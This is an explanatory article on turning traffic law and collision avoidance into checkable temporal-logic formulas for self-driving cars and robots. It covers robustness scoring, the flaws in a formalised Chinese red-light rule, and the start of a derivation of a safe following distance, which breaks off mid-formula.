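# Traffic law and hazard avoidance as checkable rules for self-driving vehicles and robots

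## What makes a safety requirement checkable by a computer?

People expect self-driving vehicles and mobile robots to obey traffic law and avoid causing physical harm. Engineers can write both expectations as rules exact enough for a computer to decide whether the machine followed them. The techniques come from formal methods, a branch of computer science developed to check that programs and digital circuits do what their designers intended. Researchers have since applied them to driving, and Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues surveyed the results in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

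Traffic law is hard for a computer to check because legislators write it for people. It uses phrases like "maintaining safe distance", while a computer receives a car's behaviour as positions, speeds and accelerations. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) set out to translate between the two in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. In practice, developers often translate the law only partly. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) report in *No More Traffic Tickets* that many traffic rules are only implicit in scattered parts of a vehicle's software, and they argue for one explicit, central set. A lawyer can dispute an explicit rule and an engineer can correct it, which is hard to do when the behaviour emerges from code in many files.

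### From a sentence to a formula

A driving examiner can judge whether a car meets the requirement "stop at a red light" without further instructions, but a computer needs more than the requirement states, starting with a record of what happened. This record, called a trace, is the sequence of states of the agent (the vehicle or robot being checked, together with its decision software) and its surroundings during one run. *ProbGuard* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for autonomous agents, takes its driving traces from Apollo, an open-source driving platform. Apollo supplies a new state every 100 milliseconds, so the trace of a ten-second approach to a junction contains about a hundred states, each with the car's speed, the colour of the light ahead and the distance to the vehicle in front.

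The computer then needs predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a single moment, such as "the light ahead is red." For "the car is moving," somebody has to choose a speed threshold, because a speed reading is rarely exactly zero. One rule in *ProbGuard*, about setting off at a green light, uses a threshold that no legislature set and counts a car as moving once its speed reading exceeds 0.5.

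Finally there has to be a time limit, since no car stops instantly, and a formula that ties the pieces together. The red-light rule in *ProbGuard*, which goes back to a provision of Chinese traffic law, has this shape:

G((red light ahead ∧ critically close) ⇒ F[0,2] stopped)

The formula means that whenever the light ahead is red and the car is critically close, the car must be at a standstill within two steps, or 0.2 seconds. Even under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, a car loses less than 6 km/h in that time, so it can keep this rule only if it is already crawling when it becomes "critically close". Whether the formula fairly represents the law therefore depends almost entirely on the distance that counts as critically close, and "stop at a red light" doesn't specify one.

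### Always, eventually and until

The letters G and F belong to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for reasoning about computer programs. LTL describes only the order of events. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds explicit time limits and measured quantities such as speed and distance. Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for rules of the road.

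Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give the standard definitions in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. G φ, "always φ", is true if φ holds at every moment from now on. F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds at some moment from now on. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it. An interval limits which moments count, so F[0,5] φ means that φ must hold at some moment within the next five seconds, or five steps if time is measured in steps. Some authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left" as examples.

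"Until" is the natural operator for waiting. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) paraphrases it as a duty to stop there until there is a safe gap, which one could write as

G(stop sign ⇒ (stopped U safe gap))

The standard "until" requires that a gap in traffic eventually appear. If traffic never lets up and the recording ends with the car still waiting, the formula is not satisfied, although the car did nothing wrong. To avoid this result, an engineer has to use a weaker "until" that doesn't require the gap to appear, or treat the case as undecided.

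The order of the symbols matters just as much. Tumova and colleagues describe an office robot that must avoid a floor coated with epoxy, and they write this requirement as ¬G epoxy, where ¬ means "not". Read strictly, that formula requires only that the robot is not always on the epoxy, so a robot that drives all over the floor and leaves once would satisfy it. The formula for avoiding the floor is G ¬epoxy. The weaker formula appears in a tutorial written by specialists, so a team that translates a whole traffic code should expect to make the same kind of mistake.

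Many traffic rules fit a single pattern:

G(trigger ⇒ F[0,K] response)

One checkable pattern requires that whenever a trigger holds, a response follows within K steps. A program can check this without storing the whole trace. It stays idle until the trigger holds without the response, then counts down from K. If the response arrives in time, the program returns to idle. If the countdown runs out, it records a permanent violation. *ProbGuard* uses this construction for its yellow-light rule, with K = 100 (ten seconds), and for a rule on yielding in traffic jams, with K = 200. The countdown as printed in the paper also accepts a response one step late. That extra tenth of a second is negligible when K = 100, but with the red-light rule's K = 2, it lengthens the deadline by half.

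### How far a rule is met or broken

A yes-or-no verdict on a 50 km/h speed limit doesn't distinguish a car going 51 km/h from one going 90. STL can therefore also assign a formula a number, called robustness. A positive value is the margin by which the trace satisfies the rule, and a negative value is the amount by which the trace breaks it. Suppose the rule is "speed at most 50 km/h", written G(speed ≤ 50), and the trace has four moments. The margin at each moment is 50 minus the speed.

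| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 44 | 48 | 52 | 47 |
| Margin (km/h) | 6 | 2 | −2 | 3 |

For "always", robustness is the minimum over time, because a single violation breaks the rule. Here it is −2, because the car's highest speed was 2 km/h over the limit. For "eventually", robustness is the maximum over time, because the condition only has to hold once. The much weaker rule "at some moment, speed at most 50" has a robustness of 6 on the same trace.

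For the remaining connectives, "not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger (*Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2025). Since "if a then b" means the same as "not a, or b", its robustness is the larger of minus a's value and b's value. An invented rule might limit a car to 20 km/h if a pedestrian is within 10 metres. With the pedestrian at 4 metres and the car at 23 km/h, a is 10 − 4 = 6 and b is 20 − 23 = −3. The larger of −6 and −3 is −3, so the car violates the rule by 3. With the pedestrian at 14 metres and the car at 48 km/h, a is −4 and b is −28, so the result is 4. The car has kept the rule, but only because no pedestrian was within 10 metres, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

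The −3 is in kilometres per hour and the 4 is in metres, so comparing them means little until both are on a common scale. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) does this by dividing each value by a nominal value for that kind of quantity.

Robustness can also be a badly misleading measure of danger. If the pedestrian is 9.5 metres away and the car is still travelling at 48 km/h, then a is 0.5, b is −28, and the rule's value is −0.5. This looks far milder than the −3 for the car that passed at 23 km/h, because robustness measures the distance to the nearest way of satisfying the formula, which here is for the pedestrian to stand half a metre further away.

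Scoring a drive by its worst moment is also a choice. Suppose one car exceeds the speed limit once, by 2 km/h, and another exceeds it by 1 km/h at each of five moments. The second car does better if the score is the largest excess, but worse if it is the sum of the excesses. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) faced this choice when writing rules for keeping clear of other vehicles in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark that scores driving software against 19 formalised objectives, and they note that it can change which trajectory ranks higher. For the rule on staying within the drivable area, they first measured how much of the car lay outside. That number stops growing once the whole car is outside, however far it then travels, so they added a term for the distance.

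The margin is still useful, especially when signals are noisy or models are imperfect, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) stress in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. If a speed sensor can be wrong by up to 1 km/h, a trace with robustness 2 certainly kept to the limit, but one with robustness 0.3 may not have. However, the margin covers only the recorded moments. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between two of Apollo's cycles, so its bumper could touch a line and leave it again without being recorded.

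### What the law demands and what prevents harm

All of this applies whether a rule comes from the law or from the physical need to keep bodies and objects from colliding. A typical physical predicate for a robot, as in *Logic-VLA* (2026), subtracts the minimum clearance from the distance to an obstacle. The robot meets the requirement as long as the result is not negative.

Whether a manoeuvre is legal can depend on more than how the vehicle moves. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) gives the example of a car that drives through a junction as the light changes. If the car crossed the line before the light turned yellow, it proceeds legally. If it crossed on yellow, it breaks the yellow-light provision, and if it crossed on red, it breaks the red-light provision, though its path may be the same in all three cases.

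British legislation defines safety and legality separately. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "safely" if it does so to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it does so with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The legal definition is looser than a formula that begins with "always", which a trace fails if it violates the condition at any moment. The statutory test depends on risk, which can't be measured from a single drive. The safety standard took longer to specify. The government's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*, with a draft statement of safety principles, followed a call for evidence that ran from June to September 2025.

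A manoeuvre can pass every rule about lanes, lights and speed limits and still be dangerous. Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) work through such a case in *MakSafe*, a system for checking driving rules against forecasts of what traffic will do next. A car moving at 5 metres per second reaches the end of its lane and can continue into a left or a right lane. The vehicle ahead in the left lane is also moving at 5 metres per second. The one in the right lane is moving at 2 and is only 5.5 metres ahead, bumper to bumper, so the car would hit it after about 1.8 seconds if both held their speeds. The physical rule in the example requires more than two seconds to collision, so choosing the right lane breaks it. Labzhaniia and colleagues do not discuss the law, but the road layout leaves both lanes open to the car. A general duty to drive with care might well forbid the right lane, but a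 computer could apply that duty only after somebody had turned it into something like the two-second rule.

Chang and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a Tesla that was driving itself entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They mention no resulting harm. If the lane was empty, the car broke the rule on keeping to the correct side of the road but endangered nobody. If a lorry had been approaching, the swerve would also have broken a physical rule.

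In formal methods, a "safety specification" is any formula saying that some undesired thing never happens. Mehdipour and colleagues warn that it need not concern safety in the ordinary sense. For example, "Stay in lane at all times" is a safety specification, although drivers routinely change lanes without danger. A proof that a car meets its safety specifications therefore shows only that the car avoids what those specifications rule out.

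### Testing, monitoring and enforcement

The same formula can be used at different stages of a machine's life. Before release, developers use it for testing. They write a scenario that sets the place, the conditions and the behaviour of other actors, then run it many times in simulation. Chang and colleagues write their scenarios as short programs in which quantities such as another car's speed are ranges instead of fixed values. One program therefore produces many different runs, each with its own trace to score. Labzhaniia and colleagues caution that even a large library of scenarios is not guaranteed to cover everything that may develop from a given traffic situation.

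A monitor is a program that checks rules against a trace without acting on the machine. It can run on a recording afterwards or live during the drive. A live monitor has only the part of the trace recorded so far. It can report that the car has broken "always at most 50 km/h" as soon as the speed exceeds 50, but it can confirm that the car kept the rule only when the drive is over. For an "eventually" rule with a deadline, it can confirm success as soon as the required event happens, but it can report failure only once the deadline has passed.

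Runtime enforcement goes further and changes or stops an action that would break a rule. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) describes a safety filter that software generates from a store of temporal-logic rules. The filter kept the vehicle's behaviour safe in a 50-step test with a pedestrian crossing some way ahead and, later, a red light at close range. This result is evidence that the mechanism works but of little else, because it comes from one scripted run.

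The consequences of a badly written rule depend on how it is used. In a test, it wastes a few hours of an engineer's time. In a monitor, it produces false alarms or false reassurance. In an enforcement system, it can make the vehicle brake hard in front of a lorry.

### Where the facts come from

A driving system usually has three parts. Perception uses cameras and other sensors to work out what is around the vehicle, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Many designs add a stage that predicts what other road users will do. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) treats perception as the foundation for any lawful reading of the road, because the predicates in a rule depend on what perception reports. In *ProbGuard*, the light's colour and the car's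 speed come from Apollo's own perception and localization modules, so "the light ahead is red" means "the perception software reports a red light ahead". If the software misses the light, the rule's trigger never becomes true, and the monitor passes a car that has run a red light.

Robustness margins help with only part of this problem. A margin of 2 km/h absorbs a speed error of 1 km/h, but Manas and colleagues point to neural networks that mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after slight tampering with the image. No margin on the car's speed or position makes up for that error. In simulation, a tester can avoid the problem by checking the rules against the simulator's record of where everything was. No such record exists on a public road, so the check is only as accurate as the sensors and the software that interprets their data.

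## How is a sentence of traffic law turned into a formula?

Under German law, a driver who pulls out to overtake must not endanger the traffic behind, and must move back to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Before a computer can check either duty, somebody has to define "endanger" and "as soon as possible" in terms of positions and speeds. Rizaldi and colleagues split the work into codification, which puts the structure of the sentence into logic but leaves words like "endanger" undefined, and concretisation, which then defines those words through measurable quantities. They found concretisation harder, and later attempts support that finding.

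### From legal text to a tested formula

In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues set out a procedure for turning German motorway rules into formulas in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They extract rules from legal sources, restate each one precisely in ordinary language, define the predicates it needs, and combine the predicates into a formula. They also have to choose thresholds and test the result on recorded traffic, and many of the problems surface at this stage.

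Teams usually start with one kind of road. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers dual carriageways and leaves out parking, breakdowns, indicator signals, road signs and poor visibility. German teams mainly work from the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), the national traffic regulation, which is based on an international treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The treaty is less concrete than national law, so it is harder to formalise.

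The text of a rule alone rarely settles what it means. The StVO never defines overtaking, for example. Rizaldi and colleagues took it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning. Esterle and colleagues found a 1968 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice under which passing is enough. A car that moves left, passes and stays left has overtaken under the court's definition, but a checker that requires a return to the right lane won't detect the overtaking.

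Rizaldi and colleagues used legal commentaries and court decisions to interpret "endanger". These allow a driver to pull out even if the car behind has to slow down, as long as it can do so safely. The formula therefore requires a safe distance to the car behind (the next section covers how to calculate one). The StVO also forbids obstructing the vehicle being overtaken, and the formula uses the same safe-distance predicate for this rule. This seems too lenient. According to the team's own legal analysis, nobody should have to brake when the overtaking car moves back in, but that car can leave the one behind enough room to stop and still force it to slow down.

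The rule is restated in ordinary language because lawyers can catch such slips only if they can read it. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff had support from a robotics law centre at the University of Würzburg for a later set of junction rules, published in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022). Esterle and colleagues leave checking by legal experts to future work.

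Writing the formula itself is fairly mechanical. Esterle and colleagues split each provision into a premise (when does it apply?) and a conclusion (what must the driver do?), add any exceptions to the premise in negated form, and break both halves down into predicates. The StVO forbids a driver to speed up while another vehicle is overtaking. As a formula, this becomes

G((to the right of another vehicle ∧ near it) ⇒ ¬accelerating)

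Choosing the thresholds is less mechanical. In tests by Esterle and colleagues, "near" means closer than 3 metres and "accelerating" means gaining speed at more than 0.5 metres per second squared. Neither number comes from the StVO. Sometimes a court sets the threshold. For example, an overtaking driver must be "substantially" faster than the vehicle being overtaken, and a German court put the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the one for trucks.

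Where no court has ruled on a value, even closely related papers use different ones. A vehicle counts as standing still below 0.01 metres per second in the motorway rules and below 0.1 metres per second in the junction rules, although two authors worked on both. The assumed reaction time is 0.3 seconds in the motorway rules and one second in the work of Esterle and colleagues.

Checking a formula against recorded traffic tests the formula at least as much as the drivers. If nearly every driver appears to break a rule, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the formula. Esterle and colleagues corrected several of their predicates this way.

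### What each team formalised and how it checked the result

Researchers have been writing statutes in logic since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff applied the approach to driving in 2015, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. According to Esterle and colleagues, the paper expresses parts of the Vienna Convention in higher-order logic, which can define distances and lanes as well as yes-or-no statements. Later work turned to the StVO.

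| Work | What it formalises | Logic | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, 2017 | The StVO's paragraph on overtaking | LTL, with predicates in higher-order logic | One simulated manoeuvre |
| Esterle and colleagues, 2020 | Six rules for dual carriageways | LTL | Recorded merging traffic in Germany and China |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, 2020 | Nine rules for motorways | Metric temporal logic | More than 2,500 recorded vehicles |
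| Maierhofer and colleagues, 2022 | Five rules for junctions | Metric temporal logic | More than 2,000 recorded and simulated vehicles |

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to LTL, as STL does, but works on yes-or-no statements instead of measured quantities.

The 2015 work identified two moments in an overtaking manoeuvre. The 2017 work needed four: the car touches the lane divider, lies fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and lies fully in its original lane. This division let a formula apply one duty to pulling out and another to moving back in. Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that their safe-distance checker gives the right answer in every case their model of braking allows. They generated the executable code from the proven definitions, which removes most doubt about programming errors, but Isabelle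 can't check whether the team interpreted "endanger" correctly.

The one test run by Rizaldi and colleagues exposed a problem with "as soon as possible". They had written the rule as an equivalence, in which the car merges back exactly when it is safe. The simulated car returned safely but not at the first possible instant, so it broke the rule. It passed once they weakened the formula to "if the car merges, it is safe to merge", but a driver who stays in the left lane for an hour also satisfies that version. Esterle and colleagues relaxed the provision in the same way, so both formulas forbid returning too early but no longer require returning promptly. Rizaldi and colleagues note that a logic with explicit time limits could allow a short delay instead, though somebody would have to choose its length.

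Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of a merge in Germany and a motorway merge in China against their rules. About 1 per cent of vehicles in the German recording broke the rule on merging alternately where a lane ends, compared with more than 2 per cent in the Chinese one. About a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind. The rules were German in both cases, so the Chinese drivers who broke them may not have broken Chinese law.

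Only 37 per cent of the recorded vehicles kept all the motorway rules tested, even though each recording lasts just several seconds. Some 78 per cent kept to the speed limit and 63 per cent kept a safe distance. Every vehicle kept the rules on U-turns, stopping and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, but the relevant situations never arose, so the recordings do not show whether those three formulas would detect a violation.

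At the junctions, about 90 per cent of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, which requires a vehicle to stop for three seconds within a metre of the line. Most of these vehicles never passed a stop sign, so compliance among those that did must have been considerably lower. Some drivers rolled through, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it. The recorded junctions had no traffic lights, so the team used simulated traffic and hand-made scenarios for the red-light rule.

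### Article 38 in full

The best worked example from outside Germany also concerns traffic lights. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that searches for situations in which driving software breaks traffic law (a later section covers what it found). Its formulas use a language based on STL, with variables that describe the road from the driver's seat, such as "the traffic light ahead", so the same formula works on any map. In an earlier language, AVUnit, users had to identify each light and vehicle on a particular map and rewrite the rule for every scenario.

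Sun and colleagues' main example is Article 38 of the regulations that implement China's Road Traffic Safety Law. The table shows the provision beside the formula. Speeds are in km/h, and distances are presumably in metres, though they don't name the unit.

| Situation in the formula | What Article 38 provides | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Green, within 2 of the stop line or junction, nobody with priority ahead | Vehicles may pass, but turning vehicles must not hinder others | Speed above 0.5 within 2 steps |
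| Yellow, on the stop line | Vehicles that have crossed the line may continue | Speed above 0.5 within 2 steps |
| Yellow, within 3.5 of the line but not on it | No express provision | Speed below 0.5 within 3 steps |
| Red, within 2 of the line or junction, not turning right | Vehicles must not pass | Speed below 0.5 within 3 steps |
| Red, within 2 of the line or junction, turning right, nobody with priority ahead | Vehicles may pass if they hinder nobody | Speed above 0.5 within 2 steps |

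None of the numbers in the right-hand column comes from the regulations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Article 38 does not state how quickly a car must move, so they chose two steps and let users change the value. The limits are different in the *ProbGuard* formulas for Chinese law in the previous section, which use two steps at a red light instead of three, and 100 at a yellow light.

Sun and colleagues define their intervals as real time but explain them as counts of steps, and they don't say how long a step lasts. In an example trace from the paper, the car reaches 85 km/h at step 39. That would be gentle acceleration if a step lasted about a second, but it would require a very fast car if a step were one of Apollo's 100-millisecond cycles. The rest of this section therefore assumes one second.

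The distances in the formula also have to be chosen. At 50 km/h, a car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 12 metres to stop. If the light turns yellow when the car is 3.5 metres from the line, the formula requires the car to stop even though it can only do so inside the junction. The German junction rule avoids this by requiring a driver to stop at a yellow light only if the car can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, which at 50 km/h takes about 24 metres.

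Two changes of meaning are more serious than the numbers. Article 38 mostly gives permissions, such as that vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green. The formula turns these into duties, so a car that waits at a green light for no visible reason counts as breaking the law. Sun and colleagues fairly class such behaviour as inefficient, but a driver who does not use a permission has not broken the clause that grants it.

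By contrast, the formula leaves out the one duty in the green-light clause, that turning vehicles must not hinder pedestrians who are crossing. Pedestrians with priority appear only in the trigger, as a reason why the car need not move. If one is ahead, the trigger is false and the formula requires nothing. A car that turns right on red straight across a pedestrian's path therefore satisfies all of Article 38 as encoded. The language could express the missing duty, since Sun and colleagues' formula for Article 52, on junctions without lights, requires the car to stand still until no vehicle with priority is ahead.

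### Three cars at a red light

For a car that is not turning right, the red-light part of the formula reads

G((red ∧ (stop line within 2 ∨ junction within 2)) ⇒ F[0,3] speed < 0.5)

Suppose three cars approach a light that stays red, each with its front bumper 1.9 metres from the line at step 0. Car A brakes and stops before the line. Car B brakes from a higher speed and stops just past it. Car C drives through at a steady 36 km/h. A negative distance means the bumper is past the line.

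| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, distance to line (m) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Car A, speed (km/h) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car B, distance to line (m) | 1.9 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Car B, speed (km/h) | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Car C, distance to line (m) | 1.9 | −8.1 | −18.1 | −28.1 |
| Car C, speed (km/h) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The trigger holds for all three cars at step 0. Car C never slows down, so it breaks the rule. Cars A and B both stand still at step 2, so they satisfy the rule, even though B crossed the line on red.

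The formula still fails under LawBreaker's variable definitions. The stop-line variable is true if a line lies within the given distance ahead. Once Car B has crossed the line, that variable turns false, and no other part of the formula records the crossing. The junction variable may still be true then, but it only triggers the same duty to stop, which Car B meets again. Robustness doesn't distinguish the two cars either, because both reach zero speed and so have the same best speed margin, 0.5 km/h.

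The rule also allows much worse driving. A car that enters the two-metre zone at 86 km/h and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops after three seconds, 34 metres beyond the line. If a step lasted only a tenth of a second, the rule would instead reject some good driving. A driver who brakes gently from 10 km/h and stops 30 centimetres short of the line would break it, because stopping takes more than a second from the two-metre mark.

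The rule doesn't reliably catch car C either. If the car had been 2.5 metres from the line at step 0, it would have been 7.5 metres past it at step 1, with no recorded step inside the two-metre zone. The stop-line trigger would never have held, so the car would have passed vacuously unless the junction variable counts a car that is already in the junction.

The source of the trouble is that Article 38 forbids passing a red light, while the formula requires a stop near one. The German junction rule keeps the prohibition: while the light is red, the vehicle must not be in the intersection or pass the stop line. A repair along these lines needs one new variable, d, the distance from the front bumper to the stop line, positive before the line and negative after it. LawBreaker has no such variable, but its language does have the operator N, "at the next recorded moment". For a car that is not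 turning right, the repaired formula is

G((red ∧ N red ∧ d ≥ 0) ⇒ N(d ≥ 0))

In words, if the light is red now and at the next moment, a car that has not yet crossed the line must not have crossed it by the next moment. Car A satisfies this. Cars B and C break it between steps 0 and 1, and so does the version of Car C that jumped the two-metre zone. A car that crossed on green may clear the junction, because its d is already negative. Because the rule applies only if the light is red at both moments, a car that crosses just as the light changes does not break it. The formula contains no speed threshold or deadline, so whoever writes it does not have to invent either.

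For a right turn, the same ban could apply whenever somebody with priority is ahead. That would restore part of the lost duty not to hinder others, but it wouldn't protect a pedestrian the car meets only after crossing the line. Whoever writes the formula must also decide whether the car crosses the line when its bumper passes over it or when its front wheels do.

Car B's behaviour is plausible. When Maierhofer and colleagues ran their red-light rule on simulated traffic, about 18 per cent of the vehicles broke it, mostly by stopping slightly too late. LawBreaker's formula would pass many of these vehicles. The simulated drivers behaved randomly, so the figure is weak evidence about real ones.

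### What happens between recorded moments

Car C could jump the two-metre zone because the formula is checked only at separate moments. Labzhaniia and colleagues raise this as a general objection when they present MakSafe. Citing the German formalisations and LawBreaker, they observe that many such works check logical compliance on traces cut into time steps, without modelling the space that vehicles continuously occupy. This is slightly unfair to the German junction and motorway rules, whose predicates do compute the area a vehicle covers, though only at the recorded moments.

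MakSafe treats a car as a stretch of lane as long as the car. It calculates the distance the car covers in time t as ut + ½at², where u is the car's speed and a is its acceleration, and marks the whole stretch of lane the car sweeps over. This always includes the positions the car passes between two samples. For two vehicles moving in the same direction, MakSafe tests for a collision only at a few critical instants, such as the moment of closest approach. A single check took about 23 to 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles.

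The formulas above cover what has already happened, while MakSafe also checks what could happen next. It gives a separate verdict for each route open to the checked car. In the lane-end example from the previous section, Labzhaniia and colleagues slowed the approaching car from 5 to 2 metres per second. The violation in the right lane then disappeared, because the car no longer reached the end of its lane within the two-second horizon.

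MakSafe's verdicts hold only if every surrounding vehicle keeps its present acceleration, so they do not account for a driver ahead who suddenly brakes. The method does not yet model curved roads or have a machine-checked proof of soundness. The two rules it implements, identifying the vehicle in front and keeping two seconds from a collision, are not provisions of law. The stretch of lane a car sweeps between two samples would show that it had crossed a stop line, but someone would still have to write the red-light rule and could repeat the earlier mistake.

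### Words that resist a threshold

To hinder someone is to make them do something they would otherwise not have done, such as brake or swerve, and better geometry doesn't help to detect that. A trace records that a driver braked, but not whether the driver would have braked anyway. The German junction rules therefore use a substitute, in which one vehicle counts as causing another to brake if the other is at most 15 metres behind it and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared or more. Under this definition, the vehicle in front can be wrongly counted as the cause when the driver behind slows for another reason, such as to read a street sign.

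"Safe" is also difficult to turn into a formula. The legal commentary that Rizaldi and colleagues consulted gives no fixed safe distance, because the distance depends on the road surface and the speeds of both cars. A formula can include these quantities, but it needs a figure for how hard each car can brake, which nobody knows exactly on a wet road.

The word "appropriate" doesn't specify a quantity. When the law requires an appropriate speed, a judge decides afterwards which circumstances mattered, such as fog, a nearby school or a ball rolling into the road. An engineer can list some of these circumstances in advance, but the word is meant to cover the ones nobody listed.

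The StVO forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, as to impede traffic. The formula in the motorway rules requires a driver with no slow vehicle ahead to stay less than 54 km/h below the highest speed allowed. On a stretch with no speed limit, the rules use a suggested speed of about 132 km/h, so the driver must stay above 78 km/h. The formula leaves out the exception for good reason, so a driver going slower than this to reach the next exit with a damaged tyre breaks the rule.

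Sun and colleagues left out provisions they found too vague, such as Article 65, which requires drivers to obey ferry staff, and part of Article 48, on priority on mountain roads. They still report that their language can describe 57 of the 60 Chinese rules that concern a vehicle's behaviour. They could test only 24 because the simulator lacked features such as railway tracks and arrow-shaped lights. Each of the 57 rules has a formula, but a formula can differ considerably from the rule's text, as it does for Article 38.

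Some of this drift is detectable. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat keeping a provision's original intent in a digital rule as an unsolved problem, because ordinary language is full of hidden assumptions. They propose combining equivalence verification, which tests whether two formal descriptions mean the same thing, with model checking, which searches a model's possible behaviours for violations. These methods could expose the missing pedestrian in Article 38, provided someone first specifies that the pedestrian matters, but they can't determine whether 15 metres is the right distance for "hinder".

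### Should engineers fix the numbers?

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that vague terms in traffic rules should be given exact thresholds. They say the rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases despite a lack of evidence. After a collision between two human drivers, often nobody knows the exact distance between the cars, so a court could not apply a statute that depended on a difference of half a metre. An autonomous vehicle records the traffic around it, which removes this reason for imprecision. Maierhofer and colleagues also expect that strict compliance need not slow traffic down, because automated vehicles react faster than people. The previous section's case for explicit rules applies to thresholds too, because driving software contains a number for "safe distance" whether or not anyone publishes it.

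But poor evidence only partly explains why laws are vague. A judge with a perfect recording would still have to decide whether a speed was appropriate next to a school. Fixed numbers also create sharp cutoffs. Under the German junction rule, a driver who waits 2.9 seconds at a stop sign fails and one who waits 3 seconds passes, although a court is unlikely to see a difference. Software that plans a route to satisfy a formula may drive right up to the limit, where a careful human would leave room. Some of the numbers also have little authority. For example, a court set the 10 km/h figure for trucks, and engineers then applied it to cars.

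The finding that 37 per cent of vehicles kept all the motorway rules can support either side. Some of the failures are surely real violations, since 22 per cent of the vehicles exceeded a speed limit, a rule that needs little interpretation. But if more than a third of drivers fail to keep a "safe distance" during a few seconds of recording, a court might well define that distance differently.

On balance, engineers have to fix numbers to test anything, and the objections apply most strongly to treating a pass as proof of legality. Much of the harm comes from hiding a number inside a formula. Maierhofer and colleagues list theirs as parameters that others can change, so a tester can run the same trace with several values. If a car breaks the stop-sign rule whether the required wait is one second or three, the choice of threshold doesn't explain the failure. A result that changes between two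 and three seconds depends on how the law is interpreted, which is a question for a lawyer.

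## How is a safe distance calculated for a car or a robot?

Engineers can calculate a safe following distance from physics once someone has decided how quickly each driver reacts and how hard each vehicle brakes. German law already suggests such a calculation. According to the legal commentaries that Rizaldi and colleagues consulted, a distance is safe if the driver behind could still stop when the vehicle in front makes an unexpected emergency stop.

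The best-known formula for cars comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a safety argument that didn't depend on mileage. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and that society would accept self-driving cars only at a thousandth of that rate. To demonstrate that rate on the road, a developer would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and repeat the drive after every change to the planning software.

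### Deriving the following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with the worst case for two cars in a single lane. The front car brakes at its maximum rate, b_f. The rear car accelerates at a rate a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b_r until it stops. The gap is safe if the rear car stops without touching the front one.

During the reaction time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ², where v_r is its initial speed, and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v covers v²/2b before it stops. The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r, while the front car, starting at speed v_f, travels v_f²/2b_f. The gap has to make up the difference:

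d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

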